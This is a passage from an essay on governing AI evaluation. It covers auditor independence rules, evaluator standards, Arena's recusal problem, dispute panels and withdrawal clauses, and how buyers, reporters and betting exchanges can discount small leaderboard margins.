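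A second California law creates a register of AI auditors. A version of the bill from before it was signed, published by CalMatters, barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from carrying out an audit if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. A similar rule at Arena would bar employees who decide how often each model appears from seeking work at the ranked developers.

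Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Dave and colleagues report that these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and stepping aside over conflicts of interest. The founding members include the evaluator METR and a Princeton University group that runs a leaderboard for AI agents, but not Arena. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, endorsed key provisions.

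Arena already has access to the models it ranks and has no known contracts in which payment depends on a score, but the third condition, recusal, is harder for it to meet. An evaluator that audits one company can hand the job to another evaluator, but Arena could not stop ranking models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft without removing many of the models that visitors come for. It could instead let an outsider make the decisions that affect a large customer, such as whether to retire that customer's model or whose private test goes first.

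Government institutes are working on common methods too. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of such institutes, issued a best-practice document for evaluators in July. A Canadian guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Arena only partly meets this standard because it publishes its code but few of its votes.

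Kalkar and colleagues propose stronger protection for both sides of a dispute. A company could challenge a finding before a separate panel of evaluators, paid from a common fund and not involved in the original assessment. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to judge. Similarly, if a developer left a leaderboard, the leaderboard could mark its models as unrated. Marking Reed College as unrated would have been fairer than assigning low values to its missing figures, as *U.S. News* did.

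But the new arrangements can repeat Arena's problem with selective publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade more developers to take part, but the public would then see mainly results that developers could accept. Requiring evaluators to at least announce each withdrawal would reduce this problem.

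### What buyers, reporters and exchanges can do

Outsiders can weaken a dominant ranking without anyone's permission by giving small differences less weight. Arena already publishes the scores and margins of error they need. If those margins are right and the top two models' scores are independent, the chance that the leader was really stronger than the model in second place was about 73% in early September 2026 and about 89% in late November. Both figures ignore any luck from private testing.

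Reporters can also consult the same few rankings for every new model, so that developers can't choose the most flattering one. A newspaper might always give a model's place in Arena's text ranking, on Artificial Analysis's index and on LiveBench, whichever one the developer mentions in its announcement. The rankings should use different kinds of measure, since three based on similar votes would share the same weaknesses.

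Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a safety finding apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested, not to a developer or brand in general. The same caution applies to headlines about which company has the "best AI". A buyer who needs a model to review contracts should look for results on long documents, or test a shortlist on her own contracts.

Betting exchanges could stop rewarding one-point leads by dividing the payout equally among all models that could be first given Arena's margins of error. In late November, those were three Google models and one from Meta, so a one-dollar payout would have been split into 75 cents for bets on Google and 25 cents for bets on Meta. Traders may prefer a single winner, and developers just outside the group would still have a reason to look for extra points.

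Such habits, like leaving the leaderboard, are risky to adopt alone. A newspaper that reports a near-tie may lose readers to one that names a winner, so each publication has some reason to keep the simpler headline. But it stands to lose much less than a developer does, and one large publication or exchange could change its practice without waiting for the rest.
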